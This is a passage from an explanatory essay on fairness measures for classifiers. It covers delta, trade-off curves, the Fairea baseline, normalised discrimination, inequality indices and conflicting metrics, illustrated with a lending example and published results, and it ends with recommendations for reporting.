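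Adjusting similarity also leaves the accuracy of *Group cut-offs* at 0.8. In Binns's example of a bank, women have worse repayment records partly because clerks were more lenient with men's deadlines, and partly because more women are single parents with unpredictable expenses. The clerks' leniency makes the records misleading, and correcting them could make parity and accuracy compatible. But the records may be accurate about defaults caused by unpredictable expenses.

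Binns holds that a refused applicant with a better raw score has grounds for complaint only if they dispute the assumption of structural injustice. Applicant 8 could accept that assumption and still object, because applicant 8 would have repaid and applicant 5 will default. Somebody has to bear the burden of the disadvantage, and under *Group cut-offs* the lender and applicant 8 share it.

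## Alternatives to delta and what to report beside it

In delta, each point of discrimination always cancels one point of accuracy. A trade-off curve instead shows the best accuracy that the available models reach at each level of discrimination, and users decide how much discrimination they will accept.

### Trade-off curves

To draw the curve, an analyst plots every model by its accuracy and discrimination score, then removes any model if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2021) calls the remaining models Pareto optimal.

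Choosing a classifier by another measure can give a different result from choosing by delta. Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, trained naive Bayes on Adult in three ways: with sex as an input, without it, and without it on massaged labels. The last row of the table shows a constant classifier.

| Model | Accuracy | Discrimination | Delta |
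|---|---|---|---|
| With sex | 0.819 | 0.135 | 0.684 |
| Without sex | 0.814 | 0.109 | 0.705 |
| Massaged labels | 0.815 | 0.068 | 0.747 |
| Low income for everyone | 0.753 | 0 | 0.753 |

An analyst who chose by delta would pick the constant classifier, which predicts a low income for everyone. The model that doesn't use sex drops off the trade-off curve because the massaged model is more accurate and discriminates less. Compared with the constant classifier, the massaged model adds 0.062 of accuracy and 0.068 of discrimination. The model that uses sex adds another 0.067 of discrimination but only 0.004 of accuracy. Anyone who can accept a discrimination score of 0.07 would therefore choose the massaged model, which correctly classifies about six more people in every hundred than the constant classifier.

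Changing the weight t that delta gives to discrimination is not always enough to reach the model one wants. Suppose the lender in the cohort of ten may use only a single cut-off and will accept a discrimination score of 0.2. Its best option is to approve only applicant 10, which gives an accuracy of 0.7 and a discrimination score of 0.2. But no weight gives this rule the highest weighted delta, because it scores above *Refuse everyone* only if t is below 0.5 and above *One cut-off* only if t is above 1.5.

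Wei and Niethammer show that every weighted sum misses models where the curve bends inwards. They recommend Chebyshev scalarisation, which takes a model's shortfall from the best achievable value on each measure, weights the shortfalls, and picks the model whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, it picks approving only applicant 10, whose larger shortfall is 0.3, compared with 0.4 for both *Refuse everyone* and *One cut-off*. A lender willing to draw lots could do better by giving each applicant that *One cut-off* approves a 50% chance of a loan. This has the same discrimination score as approving only applicant 10, 0.2, but raises average accuracy to 0.8.

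### Fairea's baseline

That lottery is the idea behind Fairea, a benchmark from Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairea*. It tests whether a fairness method does better than ignoring the original model for some people at random. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, set out the steps. The analyst replaces a random 10% of the model's predictions with the majority class, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and plots accuracy and discrimination each time. If the original model has accuracy a and discrimination score D, the majority share is m and the analyst replaces a share r, then on average

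accuracy = (1 − r)a + r·m  and  discrimination = (1 − r)D

so the baseline is a straight line from the original model to the constant classifier. A method that lowers both accuracy and discrimination makes a good trade-off if it lies above the line and a poor one if it lies below. Other methods improve both measures, worsen both, or gain accuracy at the cost of more discrimination.

For naive Bayes with sex as an input, replacing about half the predictions lowers discrimination to 0.068 and accuracy to 0.786. Massaging reaches the same discrimination with an accuracy of 0.815, so it is a good trade-off, although its delta is below the constant classifier's. A method lies above Fairea's line exactly when it beats the constant classifier on weighted delta, with t set to the original model's break-even weight (here 0.49), so Fairea's exchange rate depends on the original model.

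The choice of replacement matters too. The *Fairea* repository by maxhort includes results for replacing predictions with 0, with 1 and at random. Replacing them with the majority class gives the baseline that is hardest to beat. On Adult, replacing every prediction with 1 would reduce accuracy to about 0.25, a baseline that almost any method could beat.

Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods for reducing bias and found that 15% of cases fell below the baseline and another 34% worsened both accuracy and bias. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) reports that *FairHOME*, a newer method aimed at combinations of protected attributes, made a good trade-off or improved both measures in 87.7% of cases. That study used different tasks and measures, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

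Fairea does not measure whether a classifier treats similar individuals alike. In the cohort, replacing half of *One cut-off*'s predictions with refusals lowers consistency from 0.9 to about 0.78 on average, because neighbours can now receive different predictions by chance. Fairea also fails for some group measures. Chen and colleagues could not build a usable baseline for the difference between the groups' error rates. Refusing everyone is wrong for every person with a positive outcome, so the groups' error rates differ by the whole gap in their base rates. In the cohort, that difference rises from 0 under *One cut-off* to 0.4 under *Refuse everyone*.

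### Normalised discrimination

The discrimination score has little room to be large when a classifier approves almost nobody or almost everybody. Žliobaitė therefore divides it by the largest value possible at the same overall approval rate:

normalised score = (p₀ − p₁) / min( π/α, (1 − π)/(1 − α) )

where p₀ and p₁ are the approval rates of the unprotected and protected groups, π is the overall approval rate and α is the unprotected group's share of the population. The maximum occurs when the lender approves everyone in the unprotected group before anyone in the protected one. *One cut-off* approves four people. If all four were unprotected, the gap would be 0.8, so the actual gap of 0.4 gives a normalised score of 0.5.

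With groups of equal size, the bank that approves 2% of one group and 1% of the other scores 0.33, and the bank that approves 52% and 51% scores 0.01. Unlike the ratio of approval rates, this score is the same whether the analyst counts approvals or refusals.

On Adult, deleting sex from the inputs lowers the discrimination score substantially but the normalised score only slightly. The discrimination score falls from 0.199 in the recorded outcomes to 0.109 for naive Bayes without sex, while the normalised score falls from 0.544 to 0.513. The model predicts a high income for only 14.4% of people, when 24.7% have one, and this accounts for most of the drop in the discrimination score. Massaging lowered the normalised score to 0.297.

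Žliobaitė similarly adjusts accuracy with Cohen's kappa, (A − R)/(1 − R), where A is the classifier's accuracy and R is the accuracy of random guessing at the same approval rate. Every constant classifier has a kappa of 0, so *Refuse everyone* loses its advantage. Kappa still does not account for who deserved a loan, and *Least qualified added* scores 0.62, slightly above the 0.58 of *Group cut-offs*.

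If resources fix the number of approvals, the ordinary measures are comparable and don't need normalising. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015), also by Žliobaitė, recommends the normalised difference but says it is harder to compute. The normalised difference is also noisier when approvals are rare. With 1,000 people in each group, its standard error is about 0.18 for the bank that approves 2% and 1%, and 0.02 for the other bank.

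### Inequality indices

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrow a measure that economists use for income inequality. They first assign each person a benefit, b = ŷ − y + 1. A correct prediction gives a benefit of 1, an undeserved approval 2 and an undeserved refusal 0. With n people and a mean benefit of μ, the index is

I = (1/2n) Σ [ (bᵢ/μ)² − 1 ]

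The index is 0 when everyone has the same benefit. It is the sum of a between-group part, which is what the index would be if everyone received their group's average benefit, and a within-group part, which is the remainder.

| Rule | Overall | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group cut-offs | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Refuse everyone | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.278 |
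| Least qualified added | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| Approve everyone | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.039 |

The index needs no nearest neighbours, because it treats people as similar when they have the same recorded outcome. But it relies on those outcomes being correct, which Speicher and colleagues assume. A constant classifier can also score well on it. Approving everyone is right about only four applicants in ten, yet only *One cut-off* has a better index, because a high average benefit makes the differences between people relatively small. Speicher and colleagues prove that the fairest classifier by this index can be one that approves everybody, and that it can be arbitrarily less accurate than the most accurate one.

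The index includes differences between individuals that group measures leave out. For a logistic regression on COMPAS, overall unfairness reached about 0.6 as the threshold varied, while the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because averaging over a few large groups removes most differences between individuals, and splitting the groups further can never shrink the between-group part. A small between-group part therefore doesn't prove that group membership hardly matters.

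The two parts can also move in opposite directions. When Speicher and colleagues tightened a constraint on the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants, the between-group part fell, but overall unfairness rose over part of the range.

### How much the choice of measure matters

The broadest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who applied 17 fairness methods to eight tasks and seven kinds of model, with 50 random splits each, and recorded how each method changed four group measures. Changes in the discrimination score correlated strongly with changes in average odds difference (0.87), which combines the gaps in true and false positive rates, less strongly with changes in equal opportunity (0.69), and slightly negatively with changes in the gap between error rates (−0.15).

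LFR, for example, had an average rank of 2 for the discrimination score and 15 for the gap in error rates. It also reduced predictive performance significantly, with a large effect, in 89% of comparisons. Nearly constant predictions would produce this pattern, since they equalise approval rates but leave the groups' error rates as far apart as their base rates.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026), a study of face recognition, proposes an index of disagreement between fairness measures, where 0 means perfect agreement. It reports values of about 1.1 for one model and 1.0 for another. The study groups people by the first letter of their names (A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z), not by demographic characteristics.

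The index itself is doubtful because its printed formula compares the raw rankings without reversing accuracy, for which higher is better, and so counts perfect agreement as strong disagreement. In the table of results by group, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all put the four groups in the same order from best to worst, but the formula as printed gives 0.91. With accuracy reversed, it gives 0.02. The table's figures are also inconsistent. A group's overall error rate must lie between its false positive and false negative rates, but the A–F group has rates of 5% and 3% and an accuracy of 90%, which implies an error rate of 10%.

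Alsayed's results for different thresholds are better evidence. As the threshold rose, the gap in false positive rates approached 0 and the gap in false negative rates approached 1. At a strict enough threshold, the system accepts no false matches in any group, so the gap in false positive rates must be 0 whatever the false negative rates are.

### Several measures or one

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue for keeping measures that conflict, mainly because each one represents a view of fairness that some people hold, and dropping it removes that view from the evaluation. They add that no single formula captures a concept like fairness, and that training for conflicting goals stops a model from exploiting the quirks of one measure. The support for this last point comes mostly from other fields, such as computer vision and medical privacy.

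Dai and Xiao answer the objection that conflicting numbers will confuse regulators by saying that a regulator can set a tolerance for each measure and accept any model that meets them all. This is workable, but the tolerances can only be as good as the measures. If a regulator required accuracy of at least 0.8, discrimination of at most 0.2 and consistency of at least 0.7, *Least qualified added* would be the only one of the four rules in the cohort to pass.

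The case for fixing one measure in advance is that letting analysts choose invites abuse. Each of the four rules is best or joint best on at least one of the four measures, so anyone defending a rule can cite a favourable number. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes analysts who try many measures and publish only the convenient ones. Analysts can also keep one measure and add or remove protected attributes. If 20 independent attributes are unrelated to the decisions, testing each at the 5% level will still produce at least one significant gap 64% of the time. Statisticians can correct for the number of tests, but Meding and Hagendorff consider the defences against selective choice of measures to be at an early stage.

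Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, design an audit in which the auditor fixes the criterion, the sample and the decision rule beforehand. The verdict is pass, fail or insufficient information, and a company passes only if the data show that any gap is within the tolerance. This is much stricter than finding no significant gap. With a test set of 50 protected and 150 unprotected people and approval rates near 70%, the 90% interval extends about 0.12 on either side of the measured gap, so no classifier could pass with a tolerance of 0.05. Even with all 1,000 records in German credit, the interval would extend 0.06 on either side.

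Even after the criterion is fixed, bad statistics can give the wrong result. Huang and Hooker tested 34 Illinois car insurers for proxy discrimination, in which a rating factor stands in for race. The usual formula flagged none of them because it treats two regressions on the same prices as independent, which overstates the uncertainty. With the corrected formula, the effect was significant for all 34 insurers and large enough to flag for 16.

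The two positions are compatible if analysts commit to several measures in advance and publish all of them. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models, comes close to this. Its designers publicly registered their hypotheses and a list of what they would not test in October 2026, because they think such a test is only as trustworthy as the commitments its designers make before collecting results.

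*Qistas* uses paired tests, which don't require a search for neighbours. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe the same idea for ordinary classifiers, changing only a person's protected attribute and checking whether the prediction changes. On this test, *Group cut-offs* with cut-offs of 9 and 5 would reverse its decision on applicants 8, 7, 6 and 5, while *Least qualified added* would reverse none because it doesn't use the group label. Written test items can be flawed, however, and human reviewers of the first *Qistas* items found defects that an automated audit had missed.

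### The minimum to report

A report should give the size of each group and its approval rate after any threshold is applied. If two groups of equal size have rates of 0.6 and 0.2, readers can work out a difference of 0.4, a ratio of 0.33 and a normalised score of 0.5, and see which group did worse.

Readers need to see the model's results alongside those of the best constant classifier, computed on the same test data with the same formulas, to rule out that the model has merely stopped distinguishing between people.

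One split of the data can favour a method by luck, so researchers should repeat the experiment on many splits and report intervals. Chen and colleagues used 50 splits. Meding and Hagendorff note that very few fairness studies include intervals, although these make selective reporting harder. The spread across splits captures only part of the uncertainty, however. Fifty test sets drawn from the same 1,000 borrowers overlap heavily, and repeating the split cannot show how much the results would change with another 1,000 borrowers.

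A consistency score means little without the neighbour settings: the number of neighbours, the features and their scaling, the distance measure, the records searched, and whether people count as their own neighbours. Changing any of these can change the score even when every decision stays the same.

Finally, the report should show how individual gaps are spread, separately for each group and for people who did better or worse than their neighbours. Under *Group cut-offs*, applicant 8 would have repaid but was refused, while both nearest neighbours got a loan. The applicant couldn't learn this from the average gap.
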